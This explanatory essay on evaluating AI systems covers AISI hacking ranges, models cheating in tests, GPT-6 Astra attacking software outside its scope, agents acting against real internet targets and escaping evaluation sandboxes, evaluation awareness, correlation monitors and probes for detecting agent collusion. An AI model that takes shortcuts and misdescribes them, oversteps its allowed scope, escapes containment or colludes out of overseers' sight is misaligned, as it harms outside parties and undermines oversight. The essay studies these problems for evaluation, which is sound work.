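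Cooling Tower simulates operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier version failed there in April, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking operational technology. The May result showed that this caution was sensible.

An evaluator also has to check that a completed run is genuine. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI's search for forbidden shortcuts in smaller hacking exercises. The share of runs with such shortcuts ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). The evaluator has to read the log to find them, because asking the model afterwards is unreliable. AISI found that even when models acknowledged taking a forbidden shortcut, they often described it as allowed, possibly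 because they had misunderstood the rules.

### What the missing defenders leave open

Unlike a well-run company's network, the network in The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. In a real company, a security team that notices an intruder can shut it out partway through the attack.

To see how much this could matter, suppose each of the 32 steps carried a 1% chance of provoking a response that ended the attack. A model that would otherwise succeed 30% of the time would then succeed about 22% of the time (0.3 × 0.99³²). If the chance were 5% per step, it would succeed about 6% of the time. Nobody can tell from the undefended range which figure is closer. Counting the alerts the model would have triggered wouldn't be enough to tell, since a model might take more care if it had a reason to avoid detection.

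AISI limited its claim to these conditions. It concluded that Mythos Preview could, at the least, attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone had gained access to the network. It declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. "At the least" is also justified, because performance was still improving near the 100-million-token limit.

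The April result is worth taking seriously even though the test network had no defenders, because many small organizations have no security team either. The owner of such a business has good reason to act on it, but a bank with a round-the-clock security team needs a different test.

### A harder range

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with defences, and in December it published results from one called "Zero Energy". According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The table compares the two ranges. The details of Zero Energy's defences come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), and the number of runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

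| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to takeover | AISI built one in | AISI planted none |
| Defensive software | None | Automated protection on individual computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators |
| Defenders who respond | None | None |
| Starting point | Access to the network | Further inside than AISI intended, without login credentials |
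| Completed runs that succeeded | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this range, which means its success rate there is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. All 12 runs used the same network, so they don't show how it would do on others.

The test conditions were also unusual. A configuration error by AISI gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, so the runs don't show that the models could have broken in from outside. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines, whereas most organizations now rely on cloud services.

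The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' ability in this setting, because a larger budget or better supporting software could only reveal more of it. But 100% is not the lowest success rate to expect against a real company, because the missing security team and the head start made the task easier, and AISI had disabled safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.

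The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on computer security, made a similar distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, as saying that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization and aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The caveats therefore offer little reassurance to an organization that has worse defences than Zero Energy and nobody monitoring them.

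The same model had more mixed results on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that an AI security company set on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of them in widely used software. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. A perfect record on Zero Energy therefore doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra can break into whatever it attacks.

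### From what a model can do to what it will do

In these ranges, AISI told the models to attack. A company that gives an agent ordinary access to its computers worries instead about how often, and under what circumstances, the agent will attack something without being asked.

In September 2026 AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra's conduct that it had run before the model's release. AISI gave the model a security task with a defined scope, inside a simulation that included an imitation of the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply chain attack on software outside that scope in 29.2% of runs. (A supply chain attack tampers with software that other people will use.) GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers, the filters designed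 to block this kind of activity.

The 29.2% depends on the replies the model received. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear instructions may explain some of the behaviour but not all of it.

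All three models faced the test, so the comparison between them is more informative than any one rate. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra is more inclined than its predecessors to act this way in such a simulation. AISI concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that the model might attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. It did not claim that the model would attack outside targets in 29.2% of real tasks.

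One of those incidents occurred in AISI's own tests. On 28 July 2026 AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions. OpenAI attributes two of them to GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that AISI had not told the agents how they were allowed to use their internet connection.

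This incident is bridging evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol because the same model carried out unsanctioned attacks in a simulation and took unsanctioned action against real targets. Its misbehaviour is therefore not limited to simulated targets. The two rates are not comparable, though, because the 10 runs in 122 come from several models doing a different task, and AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Both cases also took place during security tests with the classifiers off, so neither shows how often a model would do this during a task such as updating a company's website.

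### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* means a model recognises that it is being tested. Some malware similarly checks for a virtual machine with a few lines of code, but a language model can use anything it notices, such as an implausible company name or a website with no history. AISI named this as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra simulation, because the model may have behaved differently after spotting signs that the environment was artificial.

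Hiding those signs is difficult. An April 2026 summary on AISI's blog describes an agent that AISI placed in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models tell tests from real use by showing them transcripts of both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats, which is a problem for sandbox tests because evaluators use them to test agents. The models in that study are now well over a year old.

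Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. OpenAI counts only the metagaming that a model writes out in its reasoning, so the count would miss a model that recognises a test without writing so.

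Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behavior. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) provides causal evidence that awareness can change behavior. The models in the study took covert, forbidden actions less often when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. If the same holds for GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% is too low an estimate of what it would do when it believed the situation was real. But 29.2% could instead be too high, because a model that concludes that every target is simulated may attack more freely, expecting to harm nobody.

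The share of runs in which the model recognises the test limits how large either effect can be. Call that share a. Let r be the rate of the behaviour across all runs, x its rate in the runs where the model recognises the test, and y its rate in the others. Then:

r = a × x + (1 − a) × y, so y = (r − a × x) / (1 − a)

If GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation in 10% of runs, y would lie between 21% and 32%, whatever the model did in those runs. AISI's figure would then be a fair guide to its conduct when unaware. If it recognised the simulation in half the runs, y could be anything from 0% to 58%. The comparison between models would also be less reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rate might partly reflect a different share of runs in which it recognised the simulation.

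An evaluator can give some runs a more convincing environment and others an obviously artificial one, then compare the model's conduct. If it hardly changes, the evaluator can have more confidence in the simulated rate. This method is weakest for a model that recognizes even the most convincing version as a test. Calculating x and y by sorting the runs according to whether the model mentions a test is a worse method, because it misses runs where the model recognizes the test without mentioning it, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, a model that explores more of the environment is more likely both to notice something artificial and to find a target.

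### Holding the program in

An environment built to measure what a model can do has to give it room to act, so evaluators supply it with tools, switch off the filters that would block it and set it a difficult goal. Containment matters most for a model in that state, and evaluators have often relied on the same environment to provide it. But evidence that an evaluation measures hacking ability well is not evidence that it can contain a model that hacks well. In July 2026, according to Help Net Security, AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and breached Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

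A boundary can also exist only in the instructions. In AISI's July incident, the agents were allowed to attack only the simulated network, but AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. They therefore did not have to escape from anything to reach real targets. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with an open connection and no classifiers attacked real targets, although AISI admitted that the behaviour had surprised it.

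Even a boundary that engineers have built may differ from the one they think they have. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left a testing environment connected to the internet. The configuration error in Zero Energy did no such harm, since AISI ran that range offline. But it let the models past an internal barrier that AISI believed was in place, even though the range had taken five months to design, build and secure.

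When an agent stays inside a sandbox, it may have tried to leave and failed, or it may never have tried. Only a failed attempt is evidence that the sandbox is secure. To get that evidence, an evaluator has to tell an agent to break out and give it a fair chance, with the sandbox inside a second barrier that doesn't share its weaknesses. AISI published a set of tests for this purpose, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026.

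Passing such a test shows only that the sandbox held the models tested. Zero Energy kept GPT-5.6 Sol from its goal in every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra reached its goal in every completed run against the same defences. An evaluator who had tested those defences only with GPT-5.6 Sol might have judged them adequate for its successor. Evidence about containment therefore goes out of date whenever a more capable model appears, even if the sandbox stays the same.

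Stronger containment can also make a run less informative about the outside world. Cutting the internet connection removes one way for the model to get out, but the evaluator then learns little about attacks that depend on a connection. A simulated internet, like the one in the GPT-6 Astra test, restores some of that information but gives the model more artificial material that could reveal it is being tested.

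## What does a correlation monitor tell you?

Detectors and sandboxes usually examine one text or program at a time, while a correlation monitor compares many agents, accounts or bidders. It is built to test whether their behaviour varies together more than the baseline, but the person who reads the alarm usually wants to know whether they are conspiring. People also check correlation when they want two safeguards to be separate enough that one will catch what the other misses.

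### Correlation and dependence

Two quantities are *independent* if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. Otherwise they are *dependent*. Correlation measures one kind of dependence, namely how closely the two follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 to 1:

correlation of X and Y = (average of XY − average of X × average of Y) / (standard deviation of X × standard deviation of Y)

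Independent quantities have a correlation of zero, but finding zero doesn't prove that two quantities are independent. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let Y be its square, so that X determines Y exactly. X and the product XY are each −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, so both average 0 and the correlation is zero.

A monitor can miss dependence of this kind in practice. Suppose one account trades heavily whenever another makes a large trade, whether the other is buying or selling. An analyst who correlates the first account's volume with the second's purchases, counting sales as negative, may find no correlation. Ignoring the direction of the second account's trades would reveal the link, just as Y correlates perfectly with the absolute value of X. With enough data, a low correlation is therefore good evidence against a straight-line relationship, but other relationships remain possible.

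### What makes two records correlate

Suppose an analyst notices that two petrol stations raise and lower their prices together. The table lists five possible explanations and the evidence that would help identify each one.

| Source of the correlation | At the petrol stations | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The owners fix prices together | Messages, meetings, testimony |
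| Common cause | Both stations pay the same wholesale price | The correlation disappears after the analyst allows for the wholesale price |
| Shared ownership | One company runs both under different names | Company records |
| Shared model | Both owners use the same pricing software | The correlation falls when one owner switches software |
| Chance | Two unrelated stations happened to match for a month | The correlation doesn't recur next month |

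Station owners who pay the same wholesale price can also fix prices, so finding an innocent cause for the correlation doesn't rule out an agreement. To allow for a known cause, the analyst predicts each station's price from it and correlates the *residuals*, the differences between the actual and predicted prices. This accounts only for causes that the analyst knows about and has measured.

Chance becomes a bigger problem as the number of pairs grows. A market with 39 bidders contains 39 × 38 / 2, or 741, pairs. If all the bidders were independent and a monitor flagged 5% of unrelated pairs, it would flag about 37. More data shrinks chance correlations, because the standard error of a correlation near zero is roughly 1/√N for N observations, or 0.10 for 100 auctions and 0.01 for 10,000. It doesn't help distinguish the other four explanations, since they all produce correlations that persist.

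### Why one bidder's record is not enough

Some questions about a pair can't be answered from either member's record alone. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each of the two bidders makes bids that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller receives the higher bid, and its average depends on how the two bids are related.

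| Relationship between the bids | Average higher bid | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They always match | 1/2 | The higher bid is the same as either bid |
| They are independent | 2/3 | Both bids fall below x with probability x², which gives an average of 2/3 |
| They mirror each other, so that they add up to 1 | 3/4 | The higher bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/2 and 1 |

The seller receives a quarter less from matching bids than from independent ones. Mirrored bids are just as strongly dependent, with a correlation of −1, but they bring the seller more than independent bids. An auditor therefore can't infer from the strength of a correlation how much harm it does, or whether it does any.

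Each bidder's own bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in all three cases. An auditor who sees only one bidder's record therefore sees the same kind of data in each case, and any test of that record must flag the bidder equally often. A test that flags 5% of independent bidders also flags 5% of matching ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the test has no severity against the claim that the bidders act independently. More bids from the same bidder would only confirm that the bids are evenly spread.

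Xu and colleagues checked this in a simulation. Six statistics calculated from one bidder's record detected the dependence little better than guessing (AUROC 0.50 to 0.55), even with 10,000 rounds of bids, while a test that compared the two records detected it almost every time. The proof covers only cases where a bidder's whole record, including the order of the bids, follows the same statistical pattern as a competitive bidder's.

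Xu and colleagues conclude that audits of price levels can't detect this kind of coordination. They define such an audit as one that compares a single agent's prices with a competitive benchmark, so their conclusion doesn't cover every use of price data. For example, a seller who knew how the individual bids were distributed could compare the average winning bid with 2/3. After 100 auctions the standard error of that average would be less than 0.03, so a shortfall of 0.17 would be obvious. The comparison works because the winning bid depends on both bidders. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that cartel investigators also routinely correlate bids across pairs of firms.

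### How much correlation is normal?

An auditor who has both records can measure the correlation but still needs a baseline for judging it. In a July 2026 preprint, Xu and colleagues measured dependence among AI agents and in a real market. Anyone can check the arithmetic of the two-bidder auction, but other researchers still need to confirm the measurements.

In the AI experiment, the researchers gave each of 20 language models from 19 developers three different prompts. The resulting 60 agents bid in simulated auctions for 200 rounds at each of several settings. The researchers then removed the part of each bid that an auditor could predict from what was on sale. The residuals had an average correlation of 0.053 between two deployments of the same model (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) and 0.0001 between different models.

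Those figures are for an auditor who knows all six features of the item on sale. With an auditor who knew only two and used a simpler prediction method, the correlations were 0.110 and 0.023. Much of the apparent link between agents was therefore a common response to information they could all see.

The effect of sharing a model was small. A correlation of 0.053 means that one agent's residuals account for about 0.3% of the variance in the other's, and an auditor would need about 2,800 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting it in a single pair. The correlation also varied between developers, from −0.05 to 0.17. The 0.053 comes from one setting of the models' *temperature*, which controls how randomly they choose their words. At the other four settings, the confidence interval for the strictest auditor included zero. The correlation did fall as temperature rose, as one would expect if randomness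 weakens the link.

The market data came from Ethereum, a public blockchain, where firms called builders bid to have their block of transactions added next. Xu and colleagues analysed 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days. They calculated how high an alarm's threshold would have to be to flag no more than 5% of honest pairs. After they removed pairs known to belong to the same operator, the threshold was 0.81. Leaving out pairs that bid at nearly the same time, and so might share equipment, lowered it to 0.50.

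Chance can't explain correlations that high. When the researchers shuffled the data so that only chance could link the bidders, the threshold for the largest correlation among all the pairs was 0.088. They also took 55 pairs that had bid against each other in at least 3,000 auctions, including pairs with a single operator, and varied the amount of data thirtyfold. As the data increased, the correlation that 5% of pairs would exceed by chance fell from 0.153 to 0.028, while the correlation that 5% of pairs did exceed fell only from 0.910 to 0.893.

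No one had established that the remaining pairs were honest. Xu and colleagues describe them as lawful or unattributed. If some were conspiring, the threshold is too high. The timing filter could make the threshold too low, because genuine competitors may also submit bids at the same time.

A monitor with such a high threshold still limits how much harm can go unnoticed. Xu and colleagues estimate that two bidders correlated at 0.50 would cost sellers about 0.5% of their revenue, and five about 4.6%. But the monitor would miss dependence as weak as the AI agents showed, which was about a tenth of the lower threshold. Builders don't run language models, so these thresholds may not suit a market of AI bidders. If honest bidders there were less correlated, a much lower threshold would work.

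### Counting decision-makers

Five pairs of bidders on Ethereum would be among the most likely to set off a correlation monitor. Their correlations reached up to 0.992, and the members of each pair rarely overtook each other as the leading bidder. The monitor would correctly detect that they moved together, but each pair belonged to one operator, and an operator may lawfully bid under several names.

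Xu and colleagues know of no behavioural statistic that would distinguish this from a conspiracy, so they propose that regulators ask how many independent decision-makers the market contains. The answer affects the market's measured concentration. The Herfindahl index sums the squares of the bidders' shares, so it equals 1 if a single bidder has the whole market. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized bidders that would produce the same concentration. The table uses each bidder's share of leading bids on a single day.

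| How the researchers counted bidders | Bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bidding identity separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Identities with the same known operator together | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Identities that bid very similarly together as well | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

A regulator can use these figures to decide whether the market is competitive without proving that anyone conspired. Most of the change comes from records of who operates what, which are much more direct evidence of shared control than a correlation is.

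Counting operators is also difficult because operator records cover only builders that have won a block, and they included 24 of 48 builders. Correlation can help identify the operators of the rest. It distinguished known same-operator pairs from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.951, but the 24 known pairs came from only six operators, and the confidence interval runs from 0.754 to 0.993. When Xu and colleagues grouped bidders by correlation alone, at one threshold they merged two operators that the records listed separately and split another operator's identities into separate groups.

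A court also can't determine from a count whether two separate firms made an agreement, which would require evidence such as messages or testimony. It would be a mistake to count two firms as one merely because they use the same AI model, since their bids are almost uncorrelated (0.053).

### Assuming independence without checking

People make the opposite error when they assume that two safeguards fail independently. Suppose a company has two programs check its code, and each misses 10% of faults. Multiplying the rates suggests that both miss only 1%. If p is the share that each program misses and r is the correlation between their misses, the true figure is:

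share of faults that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Second misses a fault that the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 1.45% | 14.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 91% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.5, faults get past both checkers 5.5 times as often as the company expects. The second checker is still useful, because it catches nearly half of what the first one misses. The company underestimates by a larger factor when the checkers are better. If each missed only 1% of faults, the same correlation would raise the share of faults that both miss from 0.01% to about 0.5%, which is about fifty times higher.

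Dependence can also help, because two checkers could each miss 10% of faults but never miss the same one. If the company doesn't know how their misses are related, it knows only that the share of faults that both miss is between 0% and 10%.

In AI systems, the agent that reviews a piece of work is often the same model that wrote it, with a different prompt. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, preprint, August 2026) measured how often such agents fail together. In its main experiment, one agent handed work to another over a total of 18,000 missions, and a program scored each agent against fixed rules. When both agents were copies of a small model, Mistral Small, both failed in 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed, and the correlation between their failures was 0.916. If the two failed equally often, each failed in about 95% of the missions where the other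 did.

The 90.0% doesn't come entirely from shared blind spots, because in a handoff the first agent's mistake may cause the second to fail. It is more informative to replace the second model with a different one, which significantly weakened the association in this arrangement and two others. As a check, the researchers kept one pair of identical models unchanged in every condition, and its association stayed much the same in all 15 comparisons. This makes it less likely that some other difference between the conditions caused the weakening.

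The researchers had also predicted that a model from a different company would weaken the association more than a different model from the same company would, but they found no significant effect. The company may still make a difference, but a buyer can't assume that a second supplier's model will make independent errors.

Even dissimilar programs can fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which three machine-learning programs of different types, none of them a language model, made joint errors 3.53 times as often as independence would predict. Xu and colleagues cite work by Spiro in which the forecasting errors of language models from different developers correlated at 0.77 to 0.78. Xu and colleagues suggest that models agree more on forecasts than on bids because a forecast has a right answer that every competent model approaches. Independence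 in one task is therefore weak evidence of independence in another.

Whether correlated failures do harm depends on how the parts are combined. They make a second checker less valuable, but they make a chain of stages more reliable. Suppose a job has four stages that must all succeed, and each succeeds 75% of the time. If the stages fail independently, the job succeeds 0.75⁴, or 32%, of the time. If they always fail on the same jobs, the success rate rises to 75%. If no two stages ever fail on the same job, the success rate drops to zero.

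Measuring the dependence narrows these ranges. Using data from a four-stage system, Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated the lowest success rate consistent with their measurements, without assuming independence. This minimum rose from 24.6% to 41.2% when they used 14 measurements of how the stages behaved together instead of 10. A company with two checkers can run a simpler test: plant 200 known faults and count how many get past both. The expected count is about two if the checkers are independent and 11 if their correlation is 0.5. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, or the result may not carry over to real faults.

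### Looking for collusion inside the models

Bids and failures are visible from outside the agents. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) instead compared agents' activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They built a benchmark, NARCBench, in which four agents work together. In half of the runs, the researchers secretly told two of the agents to collude and gave them a private channel.

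Four of the five methods the researchers tried use a linear probe that scores how much each agent's activations resemble those of a colluder. The fifth, Activation Alignment, is the closest to a correlation monitor because it measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another and treats low similarity as a sign of collusion. The researchers trained the probe on committees that vote between two options. They then tested the methods on committees in other subject areas, on six new kinds of task such as reviewing code and framing news, and on a game of blackjack in which two players passed hidden signals.

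| Method | AUROC on committees | Average AUROC on six new tasks | Lowest and highest among the six | AUROC on blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry Probe (how unevenly the scores are spread) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Peak Suspicion (the highest score) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Deception Split (the gap between the top two scores and the others) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.94 | 0.90 |
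| Sorted Concatenation (all the activations, in order of score) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.37 to 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Activation Alignment (similarity between agents) | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.35 to 0.79 | 1.00 |

All five methods were perfect on committees, so those results are no reason to prefer any one of them. On the new tasks, Activation Alignment was barely better than guessing on average. Its AUROC of 0.35 on code review means it usually rated the honest groups as more suspicious than the colluding ones. According to Rose and colleagues, collusion made agents' activations less alike in some tasks and more alike in others. A user who didn't know which to expect would need examples of collusion from the new task to find out. Each kind of task had only 12 runs, so the results for single tasks are imprecise, but the average drop from the committees is large.

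The blackjack results show that a detector can work well on a very different task. But a detector that ranks cases well can still miss much of the collusion when few false positives are allowed. In a later version of the paper, Rose and colleagues tested a larger model, and the best method caught 38% of the collusion on the new tasks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The benchmark also had a built-in common cause, because every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the instruction but refused it. The published type of probe could not distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). It mostly detected which agents had received the instruction, much as Kumar's deception probes responded to an instruction to lie.

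The activations do seem to contain some information about the agents' decisions. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts, let each one choose whether to collude, and trained a new probe on their choices. The probe distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed from the text. The best version caught 45% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

They also trained some agents to pursue a colluding goal with no instruction in the prompt. A probe trained on instructed agents separated these from honest agents with an AUROC of 0.995, so it was not just detecting the words of an instruction. However, at the threshold chosen on the earlier data, it flagged 21% to 28% of the honest runs. An operator would have to set a new threshold using honest runs from the new setting before relying on its alarms.

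A probe that detects only the instruction to collude may still be useful to an operator who suspects that someone has tampered with the agents' prompts. It is less likely to help with collusion that arises without an instruction. Rose and colleagues applied their methods to 480 rounds in which two agents reviewed each other's work and nobody told them to collude. In 229 rounds, at least one agent behaved in a way that the researchers counted as collusion. However, a software fault had prevented the agents from seeing enough to check the work properly, and the researchers could not say whether the agents had colluded deliberately or simply judged the work badly. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73.

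## How do test conditions get lost on the way to a decision?

The people who run a test usually know its conditions, but the people who act on the result often hear about it through an announcement, a news story or a colleague's slide. Someone can leave out a condition at each stage. Even a result reported with all its conditions can mislead if the system has changed since the test or people have started to aim at the score.

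Every summary leaves something out, and test conditions are easy to cut. The model in the earlier example solved 80% of 300 public bug reports, with an hour per task and no internet access. On a slide, this becomes "80% on programming tasks", and someone at the meeting concludes that the model can do 80% of a programmer's work.

A threshold loses information by reducing a score to a pass or fail. Suppose a company approves any model that scores at least 80% on a test of 200 questions. A model with 159 right answers fails and one with 161 passes, although the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points and the two may be equally good. A model with 198 right answers also passes, and the approval doesn't distinguish it from the model with 161. The company needs a yes-or-no decision, but problems start when another department relies on the approval for work that needed a pass mark of 95%.

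Results also go out of date. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's Cooling Tower range in April 2026, but a newer version completed it a month later. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so someone who knew only the name had no reason to think the April result was out of date.

Sometimes the test conditions are stated clearly, but the reader still uses the result to answer a wider question. For example, a parent who wants to know whether a school teaches well may look up its average exam mark, which also depends on which children attend. Even if a note under the league table explains this, the parent may still treat the mark as a measure of teaching.

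### When people aim at the measure

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it as a means of control. He was writing about monetary policy, but *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If inspectors judge schools by the share of pupils who pass an exam, a school can raise that share by concentrating on the pupils just below the pass mark, but the weakest and strongest pupils may then learn less.

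Choosing among results can inflate a score even if the system stays the same. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. Its average score is 70%, but if the developer runs the test ten times and publishes only the best score, that score will average about 75%. The model did achieve the published score, but the developer left out that it was the best of ten runs.

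Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports their comments on the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fortune had compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures changed after publication. For example, the model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

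The edits don't prove that OpenAI was benchmaxxing. According to TNW, most of them favoured OpenAI, but some raised the scores of Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the hours before a launch because the model version, the harness and the grading are still changing.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, so a score that people aim at can still be informative. Developers had good reason to aim for high scores on SWE-bench Pro, yet much of their gain came from tasks that OpenAI did not fault in its audit.

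### Press releases and news

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked where exaggeration in health news, often blamed on journalists, came from. They collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories.

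The researchers graded the claims in all three kinds of text. On their scale for causal claims, "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. They didn't assess whether the paper itself was right.

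| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A stronger conclusion about humans from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For causal claims, these rates imply that about 75 of some 105 exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. Journalists added some exaggeration, but most of it was already in the universities' releases. The study was observational, so it can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may be tempted to overstate the same findings. Still, the gap between 81% and 18% is large, and journalists often work directly from the release.

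A press officer might exaggerate to get more coverage. Releases with each kind of exaggeration reached the news about 7 percentage points more often, but chance could easily explain differences of that size. The confidence intervals extend above 20 points, so a substantial advantage is also possible. Sumner and colleagues also found no sign that caveats discouraged coverage. Among releases about correlations, 69% of those with a caveat about the causal claim got coverage, compared with 51% of those without one, though few releases had such a caveat.

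### Summaries by language models

Many people now ask a language model to summarize research for them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

- dropping a quantity, so that a claim about 75% of patients becomes a claim about "patients"
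- moving from the past tense to the present
- turning a finding into a recommendation

In one trial, two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B generated a sentence describing the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, without mentioning the doses, the period or the placebo.

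The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained any of these kinds of broad conclusion. Twenty percent of the original abstracts did.

| Model | Asked simply to summarize | Also told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Most models generalized more in their summaries when told to avoid inaccuracies, and Peters and Chin-Yee can only speculate about why. The Claude models stayed closest to the originals, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

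Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by three of the models with experts' summaries of the same 100 medical articles, written for a digest read by doctors. They describe the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations, but their figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio, and the paper labels it as one. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad generalization, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. A reader who remembers only "five times" will overestimate the difference.

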